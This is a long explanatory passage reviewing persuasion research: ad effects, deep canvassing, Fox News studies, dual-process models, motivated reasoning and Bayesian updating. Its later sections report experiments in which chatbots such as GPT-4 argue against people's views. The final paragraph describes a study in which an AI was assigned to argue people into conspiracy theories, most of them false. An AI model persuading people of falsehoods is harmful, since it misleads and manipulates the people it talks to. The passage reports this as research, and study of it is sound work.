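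An imbalance between the campaigns is most likely to matter in television advertising. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw have studied these ads across many American elections and find small effects on each person that can add up in a competitive race. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that they also concede there are "significant limitations" to what researchers know about the ads.

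Votes in presidential elections are also unusually hard to change, because voters have known the parties for years and hear about the candidates every day. In the advertising archive, the average effect was almost three times as large in the 2018 races as in the 2020 presidential race. A similar contrast appeared in one of Kalla and Broockman's experiments, in which canvassers in North Carolina left flyers about two other races. The flyers raised support by about 3.5 points in the race for governor, where voters could rely on party labels, but that effect was not statistically significant. They raised it by about 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court. Some voters may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey, which would exaggerate both figures. Even so, presidential elections are a poor guide to how easily people change their minds on questions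 where they have no party to follow.

Finally, advertising may change what people think about more than what they conclude. A voter who trusts one party on the economy and the other on immigration can switch sides if immigration comes to seem more urgent, without changing her mind about either issue. In a study of the 1968 election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the issues undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important closely matched those the news covered most. That correlation doesn't show whether the coverage shaped the voters' priorities or reflected them.

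If an advertisement changes votes in this way, the experiments above should detect it, since they record how people vote regardless of their reasons. They would miss the effect of a campaign that got every newspaper to write about immigration, because the control group would read the same newspapers.

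## Does a person in conversation persuade better than a broadcast?

When Lazarsfeld's team asked voters in Erie County what had influenced them in 1940, many mentioned conversations rather than newspapers or the radio. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this into a theory in *Personal Influence* (1955), based on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about what had prompted their recent changes of mind on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. In their theory, the two-step flow, ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely, and from them to friends and relatives who follow it less. An opinion leader needn't be prominent, and might influence her neighbours' views on films but not on politics.

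Later researchers kept only part of this theory. When they surveyed people about major news events, many had heard the news directly from the media, not from an opinion leader. Opinion leaders also take advice from each other, so influence spreads through a network rather than in two steps. But the theory's distinction between hearing about something and being persuaded of it remains useful, since a voter may learn about a candidate from television and make up her mind after talking to her sister.

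The Decatur study relied on people's own accounts of what had changed their minds, and a talk with a sister is easier to remember than a half-noticed advertisement. Experiments avoid this problem, but researchers can't easily randomise what friends say to each other. The best-known field experiments on conversation therefore use strangers, who are trusted less than friends and can't bring the subject up again next week.

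### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without criticising it and exchanges personal stories with them. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the technique after Californians voted to ban same-sex marriage in 2008.

In late 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a short conversation of this kind could lastingly change opinions on same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found problems with the study when they tried to repeat it, and *Science* retracted it in May 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), LaCour had admitted falsifying some details, including some about how he collected the data. PBS reports that he denied the claims against him but said he had no proof because the original data had been destroyed. The retraction left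 open whether the technique works, because it had not been tested.

Broockman and Kalla then tested it themselves in Miami, on prejudice against transgender people. Canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to compare it with what transgender people experience. The control group talked about recycling. Of the 1,825 people on the list, 501 came to the door. The conversations about prejudice lasted about ten minutes and made voters' feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a rating scale. Voters were still more accepting three months later.

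The evidence that the conversations increased support for a law against discrimination is weaker. The researchers found no difference in support in the first two surveys, and found one only after they added a definition of "transgender" to the question. They recorded their reasons for this change before running the new survey.

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report three larger experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. As in the Miami experiment, they measured attitudes in surveys that seemed unrelated to the canvassing. The table shows the results of all four experiments, with effects averaged over the follow-up surveys:

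| Conversation | Subject | Share of list reached | d, everyone reached | d, those who began the conversation | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep, Miami | Transgender people | 27% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Doorstep, stories and arguments | Unauthorised immigrants | 30% | 0.08 | 0.12 | about 4.5 months |
| Doorstep, arguments only | Unauthorised immigrants | 30% | 0.02 | 0.03 | about 4.5 months |
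| Doorstep, personal stories and a video | Transgender people | 22% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Doorstep, video story only | Transgender people | 22% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Telephone, personal stories | Transgender people | 19% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

These effects are small. In the immigration experiment, the full conversation raised the share of pro-immigrant policies people supported by an average of 2.2 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The share they strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, so some of the change probably came from existing supporters becoming firmer.

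The duration of the effects is more impressive. The effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week and still 0.08 after three to six months, even though Donald Trump was campaigning against immigration for part of that time.

The later doorstep effects were about half as large as those in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had expected a drop, because the new canvassing organisations had less experience. The Miami figure may also have been too high by chance, since it came from only 501 people.

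In the immigration experiment, about 70% of the people who came to the door and were assigned to the full conversation finished it, and 77% told the canvasser a personal story. But canvassers reached only 30% of the list, so about one in five people on it had the whole conversation. Everyone on the list had also answered a mailed invitation to a survey. Fewer than 4% of those invited did, so the people on the list may have been unusually willing to talk to strangers. Kalla and Broockman found that weighting the sample to resemble registered voters typically made the effects slightly larger, but weighting can't correct for an unmeasured difference in sociability.

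### What makes the conversation work?

In the immigration experiment, the arguments had no detectable effect without the stories. Removing the stories also shortened the average conversation from 11 minutes to 5, so the extra time could explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman point out that longer conversations did no better in their next experiment, where the video-only version took 7.7 minutes and the version with personal stories took 10.5.

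That experiment also casts doubt on the original explanation of the Miami result, which was that voters changed their minds by recalling how others had judged them. In the video-only version, canvassers showed voters a clip of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet. The canvassers didn't tell their own stories or ask for the voters' stories, and the effect was about the same as when they did, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

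*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good listening makes a persuader more effective. Professional canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised separately whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's impression of the canvasser and made them think more about what they heard, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

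This result is surprising because many scholars and practitioners assume that listening helps. The participants in this experiment had already agreed to talk, so listening may still help at the door, where an irritated voter can end the conversation before the story begins.

Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, distinguish three ways of using stories and find support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the group concerned. If hearing about those experiences is what matters, a recording should work nearly as well as a live conversation. Chen and colleagues used the teacher's video from earlier research by Santoro's team. It changed views about as much as a conversation with an AI chatbot whose instructions drew on deep canvassing, both immediately and five weeks later. But the chatbot conversations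 were hardly deep, since the median participant typed only about 100 words.

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a recorded face and voice add to a message. It reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips, one using political advertisements and the other videos about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing. Compared with the transcript, video made people more confident that the events had really happened, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. Its advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11.

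Whether that advantage is "minimal" depends on the comparison. The transcripts changed attitudes by only 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, so in the first experiment video roughly doubled the effect. But a transcript is probably less persuasive than an article written to be read, so comparing video with a transcript probably exaggerates video's advantage over text. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may also catch the attention of people who would scroll past text.

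Meeting face to face may similarly help more by getting people to stay for the conversation than by changing the minds of those who do. The telephone conversations had half the effect of the doorstep ones among everyone reached, but nearly the same effect among those who began the conversation (0.08 by phone and 0.10 at the door). These figures imply that only about half of the people who answered the phone began the conversation, compared with about 80% of those who answered the door.

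### Partisan television

Viewers of partisan news channels choose to watch them for hours every week. The conservative channel Fox News became available on cable in about a fifth of American towns between 1996 and 2000. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where Fox had arrived. The channel's arrival was not randomised, but DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that it was largely a matter of chance after controlling for other differences between towns. If cable companies favoured towns that were already moving to the right, the estimate is too high.

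DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because measures of Fox's audience differ, and the same change in votes implies a higher persuasion rate if fewer people watched.

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), they recruited roughly 800 people, 92% of them Republicans, who reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. They randomly assigned more than 300 of them to watch CNN instead for $15 an hour, and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

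The published article's title states its main result: *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. Broockman and Kalla also found evidence of "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. A partisan channel can therefore influence its viewers through what it leaves out, even if everything it broadcasts is accurate. The experiment may understate the effect of changing channels completely, because the researchers never told participants to stop watching Fox, as Truth or Fiction notes.

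The payments also show how hard it can be to get people to watch the other side. Paying someone $15 an hour to watch this much CNN for a month costs a little under $400. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences don't want to watch the alternatives.

### Effect per contact and reach

None of these experiments compares a doorstep conversation with a broadcast using the same people and the same question. The evidence favoring conversation comes largely from comparing how long effects last in different studies. The effect of the Texas television advertisements disappeared within a week, while the immigration conversations still had an effect months later. This isn't a fair test, because changes in views of a candidate may fade faster than changes in views of a policy. A human presence also isn't enough on its own, since canvassers who used arguments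 without stories had almost no effect.

Conversation also takes a lot of labour. In the immigration experiment, canvassers spent an average of 11 minutes with each person who answered the door and was assigned to the full conversation, and support for a typical policy rose by 2.2 points. At that rate, it takes about 45 conversations, or just over eight hours of talking, to gain one supporter. This doesn't include walking between houses, knocking on doors that nobody answers or the two months the organisations spent preparing. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and at that rate the talking alone would cost more than £1,100 per supporter. Volunteers are cheaper, but a campaign has to find and train them.

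A broadcaster can reach another town without hiring anyone to talk to its residents. In a city with 100,000 voters, a half-point gain from Fox News is 500 votes. Winning 500 supporters for an immigration policy on the doorstep would take about 4,200 hours of conversation, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. A vote and a policy opinion aren't equivalent, but the difference in labour is large enough to explain why campaigns rely heavily on advertising even if a good conversation has more effect on each person. Software that can hold thousands of conversations at once would remove most of this labour, though it would still need to find people willing to talk.

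## Do people weigh arguments or go by shortcuts?

In the canvassing experiment on immigration, arguments had no detectable effect without personal stories. But chatbots changed attitudes towards petitions most when they relied on information. One long-standing explanation for such differences is that arguments persuade only the people who think about them, while everyone else goes by simpler signals. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) say that two theories built on this idea inspired most persuasion research in the 1980s and 1990s, but they reject both theories.

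### Two models of the same idea

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model in full in 1986. Elaboration is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message, for instance by checking them against what one already knows. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002), a conference paper, gives the example of buyers who have more reason to study the arguments for a house than for a detergent. Some people also enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability includes knowing enough about the subject and not being distracted.

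People who are motivated and able to think about a message take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They judge the arguments, and the message persuades them if it prompts more agreement than objections. People who lack either the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the length of the message. The routes are two ends of a scale, so the more people think, the more the quality of the arguments should matter and the less the cues should.

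Making people think therefore helps a persuader only if the arguments are good. If they are bad, a careful reader will find the flaws, so the persuader would do better with a distracted audience. The model also predicts that attitudes based on careful thought last longer than those based on cues.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, proposed a similar theory, now called the heuristic-systematic model, which describes the rules behind the shortcuts in more detail. For example, people may assume that experts are usually right, or that they will agree with someone they like. Following such a rule saves effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expects people to study the arguments (systematic processing) when being right matters to them, and otherwise to use the rule (heuristic processing).

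Both kinds of processing can also happen at once. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* describes an experiment in which people read a message from a source with high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, only the source affected their attitudes. When it seemed important and the arguments were clearly strong or weak, the arguments affected their attitudes and outweighed the source if the two conflicted. But when the task seemed important and the arguments were ambiguous, the source's credibility influenced how people interpreted them, so a cue can affect even a careful reader.

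### Three arguments or nine

The number of arguments in a message is a useful test of these models because it can persuade people in two ways. People who study nine good arguments have more reasons to agree than people who study three, while those who only notice that there are nine may assume that the case must be strong.

In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students a message proposing that they be required to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They told some students that the exam might start the following year, and others that it was ten years away and so wouldn't affect them. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were all strong or all weak.

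Students whom the exam would not affect had little reason to think about the arguments, and they agreed more with nine than with three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite this result as evidence that people use length as a shortcut. Students whom the exam would affect had a lot of reason to think. They also agreed more with nine strong arguments than with three, but they agreed less with nine weak ones than with three.

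Chaiken's earlier experiment gave a different result. Her students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for dividing the academic year into trimesters. He gave either two arguments or six, after either praising undergraduates as mature or calling them immature. Some students expected to discuss the same subject at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same subject were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likeability made no significant difference. The other students were more persuaded when he was likeable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference.

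So extra arguments swayed uninvolved students in one experiment but not in the other. Perhaps six arguments look less impressive than nine, or the administrator's remarks gave students an easier cue to use. But neither model predicts precisely which cue people will use, so both results are compatible with both models. A persuader therefore can't be sure that length alone will impress inattentive readers.

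Chaiken also tested whether opinions changed by careful thought stay changed longer. About ten days later, an interviewer phoned the students, supposedly for a campus opinion survey. As predicted, opinions changed by the arguments had persisted better than opinions changed by likeability. However, the students still expected to be called to the discussion session, which didn't exist. Those who had read about their own discussion topic therefore had a reason to keep thinking about it, which could have preserved their new opinions regardless of how carefully they had read the interview.

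### How well have the predictions held up?

Other early experiments found the same pattern with different cues. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, found that the source's expertise had more effect on students with little at stake, while the quality of the arguments had more effect on students with more at stake. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern for magazine advertisements with celebrity endorsers. Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, also found it outside the laboratory, in a field experiment on the risks of coal power with adults of various ages and levels of education. Credible sources were more persuasive than less credible ones, but only among people who were less likely to think about the message.

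It also matters why people care about a topic. In their meta-analysis *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) found the predicted pattern when the outcome affected people's own interests, but people were simply harder to persuade when the topic touched on their values. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, found that having something at stake increased the advantage of strong arguments only among people who knew little about the topic. This suggests that the classic results depend partly on the choice of topics, such as trimesters and new exams, on which few students had firm views.

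The best-known replication failure comes from Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments, mostly at about 20 universities. One of the ten was a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, again about a comprehensive exam. In the original, the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones was larger among students with a high need for cognition than among those with a low one. Many Labs 3 tested 2,365 people, roughly 20 times as many, and found no such difference.

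*Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the replication outcome as "mixed". Participants found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, but argument quality explained only about 3% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 59% in the original 1983 study.

Petty and Cacioppo responded that the replication might have been flawed. For example, it measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the 34 on the full scale. The shorter questionnaire is less reliable (0.67 versus 0.87), which makes real differences between people look smaller. But those reliabilities imply that the variation explained should fall by about a quarter, and in the replication it fell almost to zero.

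Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then tested some of the suspected flaws in an experiment published in 2017. Their revised procedure reproduced the original pattern, and the Many Labs 3 procedure did not. The replicators then repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) report in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* that the revised procedure reproduced the pattern again. But the pattern explained only about 2.4% of the variation, compared with 17% in 1983, and the revised procedure did not do significantly better than the Many Labs 3 procedure (p = 0.135).

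The effect therefore seems to be real but far smaller than in the original experiment. It is still unclear why Many Labs 3 missed it, because detecting a difference between two procedures takes many more participants than detecting the effect itself.

These replications compared different kinds of people. They didn't test the effect of making a subject matter more to someone, as the 1984 experiment did. Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which covers the wider body of research, supports the model's prediction that strong arguments have a larger advantage over weak ones when people are motivated and able to think. But if the experiments he pooled resemble the one from 1983, the true difference is probably smaller than their average.

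### What makes an argument strong?

Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by having other students list their thoughts about each one, and called an argument strong if these thoughts were mostly favourable. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* recounts O'Keefe's objection that this makes one of the model's main findings true by definition, like finding that bachelors are unmarried. If a strong argument is one that wins over people who think about it, then strong arguments are bound to persuade people who think.

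This objection applies to only part of the model. The claim that people who aren't thinking are affected less by the quality of arguments and more by cues isn't true by definition. But the objection does mean that nobody can use the model to work out how to write a strong argument. A persuader has to test arguments to find out which are strong, as with the campaign messages in earlier sections.

According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, these experiments also mixed up how likely a consequence is with how desirable it is. Readers can judge the argument that an exam would raise graduates' salaries, for example, by how likely the raise is or by how much they would welcome it. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* and found that arguments about more desirable consequences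 were more persuasive. Students who prefer the "strong" arguments for an exam may therefore just want a higher salary. The classic experiments show that involved readers respond to what a message says, but they are weaker evidence that those readers can tell good reasoning from bad.

### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that weighing arguments and using cues are the same process, because people are drawing a conclusion from evidence whether that evidence is an argument or a speaker's credentials. For example, one student might conclude that exams are a good idea because they raise salaries. Another might conclude the same because a professor of education recommends exams, and professors of education know about such things.

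Kruglanski and Thompson attribute the classic results to how experimenters present the evidence. Cues are usually short and come first, while arguments are long and come later, so people who make little effort get only as far as the cue. Chaiken's interview, for example, had one paragraph of praise or insults before the arguments began. If this explanation is right, changing the length should change the result. In Kruglanski and Thompson's own experiments, a long account of the source's expertise had more effect on involved readers, and brief arguments could persuade uninvolved ones.

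Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply that it has always allowed the same feature to serve as an argument in one situation and a cue in another. This makes the model harder to refute and hard to distinguish from Kruglanski and Thompson's theory by experiment. The practical difference for a persuader is small. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, a short, simple argument may work best on an inattentive audience, without a celebrity endorsement.

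### Arguments written by machines

An LLM can write nine arguments almost as easily as three. Both dual-process models predict that the extra arguments will help persuade inattentive readers if those readers take length and fluent prose as signs of a good case. With attentive readers, the extra arguments should help only if they are good. Chatbots tend to persuade more when they make more factual claims, as a later section discusses. This tendency is compatible with readers either weighing the arguments or relying on shortcuts.

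Researchers could test whether people weigh a chatbot's arguments or go by shortcuts by repeating the 1984 experiment with a chatbot. They would vary the number and quality of its arguments separately, among people with more and less at stake, and measure attitudes again some weeks later. If weak arguments worked as well as strong ones and the effect soon faded, the chatbot would mostly be persuading through length.

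The chatbot itself may also be a cue. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that most experiments don't measure how participants see the AI. People may defer to a chatbot because they think it draws on all available knowledge, or dismiss it before it has made an argument because they think it is politically biased. Wardle, Brown and Scales also studied transcripts of a chatbot trying to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants rejected its arguments because they thought it believed whatever it was told.

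Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to test whether making people engage with arguments increases persuasion. An LLM is useful for this because it can make a similar case in a consistent tone to thousands of people, either in a single message or in a conversation. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about the teaching of controversial topics in schools. In both, the AI argued against the participant's own position in one of four ways:

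- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and political views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no arguments and encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change their minds

Argyle and colleagues found that the first three methods had similar effects, although they had expected the general message to have the smallest effect and each later method to do better than the one before. The interview, which they had expected to work best, was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The methods that worked moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

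These results are evidence against the idea that conversation makes arguments more persuasive by getting people to think about them. But Argyle and colleagues caution that a short chat is only one way to make people think, and that longer or repeated conversations might do more. The participants also heard a case against their own view, so thinking harder may have helped them come up with objections.

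The experiments were also less sensitive than they appear. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences between methods of more than about 1.5 points. With effects of 2.5 to 4 points, one method had to be roughly 40–60% more persuasive than another for the difference to be reliably detected. The experiments would probably have missed a conversation that was a quarter more persuasive than a message, though a gain of that size would be useful to a campaign.

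The experiments didn't test two of the elaboration likelihood model's predictions. The AI tried to make a strong case whenever it argued, so the results can't show whether thinking increases the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. The experiments also measured attitudes in the same session as the persuasion, so we don't know whether the people who had a conversation would have kept their new views for longer.

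## Do people update on evidence they dislike?

When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's own positions, attitudes still moved by a few points. A long line of research suggests this should be difficult because people engage in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Evidence against their view might then leave them unmoved, or even more convinced they were right. The rival account is parallel updating, in which groups that disagree move in the same direction, by similar amounts, in response to the same evidence.

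### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known evidence for motivated reasoning comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting the opposite. After reading about each study's methods and critics' objections to them, the students rated how convincing the study was and how much their views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

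Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the one that did not, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Supporters reported that the two studies together had made them 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, while opponents reported becoming 1.7 points less favourable. Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence pushes people with opposing views further apart.

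In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them to be weaker. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge found the same bias when people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. When participants could choose whose arguments to read, they mostly chose their own side's. Their attitudes also became more extreme during the experiment, especially if they had strong views or knew a lot about politics.

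However, most of these measures show how people judge an argument, and someone can dislike an argument and still be moved by it. The evidence that people's views moved further apart is weaker. People who read mostly their own side's arguments should become firmer in their views even if they weigh each argument fairly. Lord and his colleagues also asked students how much their views had changed, instead of comparing their views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) likewise found polarisation in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation is real but infrequent.

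The original experiment also had no comparison group that read different evidence. Its data show some sign of parallel updating, since both groups of students reported moving toward a study's results when they had seen only those results and not yet the details and criticisms.

### Giving people different evidence

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with updated versions of the original materials. They randomly assigned people to read two reports that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, one of each, or a combination that included inconclusive reports. 686 people took part, according to the errata on Coppock's website.

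People who read two reports supporting the deterrent effect of capital punishment believed in it more than people who read two reports against it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was nearly the same among supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Both groups changed their belief more in response to reports they disliked. Each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief by 0.36 points, while each report in favour raised it by only 0.12, probably because supporters already believed in deterrence and had little room to move up the scale.

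Support for capital punishment itself changed less evenly, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The effects on opponents were not statistically significant. The difference needn't be bias, since someone who thinks executions are wrong even if they deter murder has no reason to support them after learning that they do.

Guess and Coppock also looked separately at the 118 people who, like all the Stanford students, had read one report of each kind. These people again rated the report they agreed with more highly and said they had moved further towards their own side. So the 1979 result replicates, but people's own accounts of how their views changed are a poor guide to how the evidence changed them.

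In a second experiment, 1,169 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. Some saw one video from each side, and served as the comparison group. Relative to that group, people who already favoured a high minimum wage lowered the amount they wanted by $1.70 an hour after two videos against raising it. People who favoured a low one raised theirs by about $0.60 after two videos in favour, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment took place about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando and tested evidence on gun control, which had little effect on anyone. The clearest change was a drop of 7 or 8 percentage points in support for stricter gun laws among people who favoured them, after they saw evidence that such laws don't work.

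Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock calculate that this pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance, but their calculation overstates the certainty because many of the estimates come from the same people and so aren't independent. They also acknowledge that averages can't rule out that some individuals moved against the evidence. If evidence moved 80 people up one point and 20 down one point, the average would still rise.

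*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) makes the same case using 23 randomised experiments. An op-ed, video or summary of research typically moves opinion by about five percentage points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Ten days later, a third to a half of the effect remains. This finding applies to facts and arguments, not to messages about where a party stands, which can push the two parties' voters in opposite directions.

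In one of these experiments, people read an op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among participants recruited online, it raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among policy professionals in Washington, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. Coppock describes this as persuasion in parallel, and both parties moved in the same direction. But Republicans moved about twice as far in both samples, and the difference among the online participants is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that disliked arguments don't backfire, but weaker evidence that everyone responds equally.

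### How much should the same evidence move two people?

Bayes' rule describes how a perfectly consistent reasoner would revise a belief. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a study's result is twice as likely if a policy works as if it doesn't. A believer who is 80% sure that the policy works has odds of 4 to 1. The result doubles them to 8 to 1, or 89%. A doubter who gives the policy a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 2, or 33%. Both have moved in the same direction and doubled their odds, but they are still 56 percentage points apart. So continued disagreement after seeing the same evidence doesn't show that anyone has reasoned badly.

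Suppose instead that the doubter distrusts the people who ran the study, and thinks the result is only 1.2 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. Her odds go from 0.25 to 0.3, a probability of 23%. She has moved three points instead of 13, which looks like stubbornness to someone who trusts the study.

A likelihood ratio of 1.2 doesn't require extreme distrust. Suppose that honest researchers would get this result two times in three if the policy works and one time in three if it doesn't, while dishonest ones would report it regardless. If the doubter thinks there is a 43% chance that the researchers are honest, the result has a probability of

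0.43 × 2/3 + 0.57 ≈ 0.86 if the policy works

0.43 × 1/3 + 0.57 ≈ 0.71 if it doesn't

The ratio of the two is about 1.2. If she thought the researchers tended to report the opposite of the truth, the ratio would fall below 1 and the study would make her more doubtful. Differences in trust can therefore produce polarisation without motivated reasoning. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that results like those from Stanford are consistent with people evaluating the evidence without bias.

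It can also be reasonable to trust a source less because of what it reports. If your bathroom scales show that you gained ten kilos overnight, you should doubt the scales. Similarly, a student with good reasons to think that the death penalty doesn't deter murder should suspect a flaw in a study that finds it does. So we can't tell from the students' ratings of the two studies alone whether they were protecting their views or using what they already knew.

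### Can experiments separate bias from distrust?

Much of the research on motivated reasoning doesn't separate the effects of people's motives from those of their prior beliefs. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) point out that researchers typically show the same evidence to supporters of both parties and attribute any difference in their reactions to party loyalty. But the two groups usually also start with different beliefs about the subject, which could explain the difference. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) similarly argue that someone who rejects a scientific report on climate change may be trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

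The political scientist Andrew Little models people who care about being accurate but also want to believe a certain thing. In his model, such a person ends up with the same beliefs as someone who has no such wish but started with a different view. Researchers therefore can't tell the two apart by watching how people respond to evidence, unless they know what each person believed at the start and how much that person trusts the source.

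The economist Michael Thaler designed experiments to get around this in *The Fake News Effect*. He asked people factual questions with political implications, and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. Each person then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their answer, and had to judge whether the message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

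People had just said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so neither message should have made the source seem more honest. But they trusted the source more when its message favoured their own party. If people gave their true midpoint, prior beliefs can't easily explain this, so it is some of the best evidence for motivated reasoning.

Thaler's result is compatible with Guess and Coppock's, because a person can give unwelcome evidence less weight than it deserves and still move a little in its direction. Why people underweight the evidence also matters to a persuader. If they distrust the source, a more credible one should help, but if they are resisting the conclusion itself, changing the source may do little.

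### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for parallel updating. Someone who believes in a cover-up has a reason to distrust almost any evidence against it, so their likelihood ratio should be close to 1. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

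This result would be reassuring if AI could not persuade people of falsehoods just as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false.

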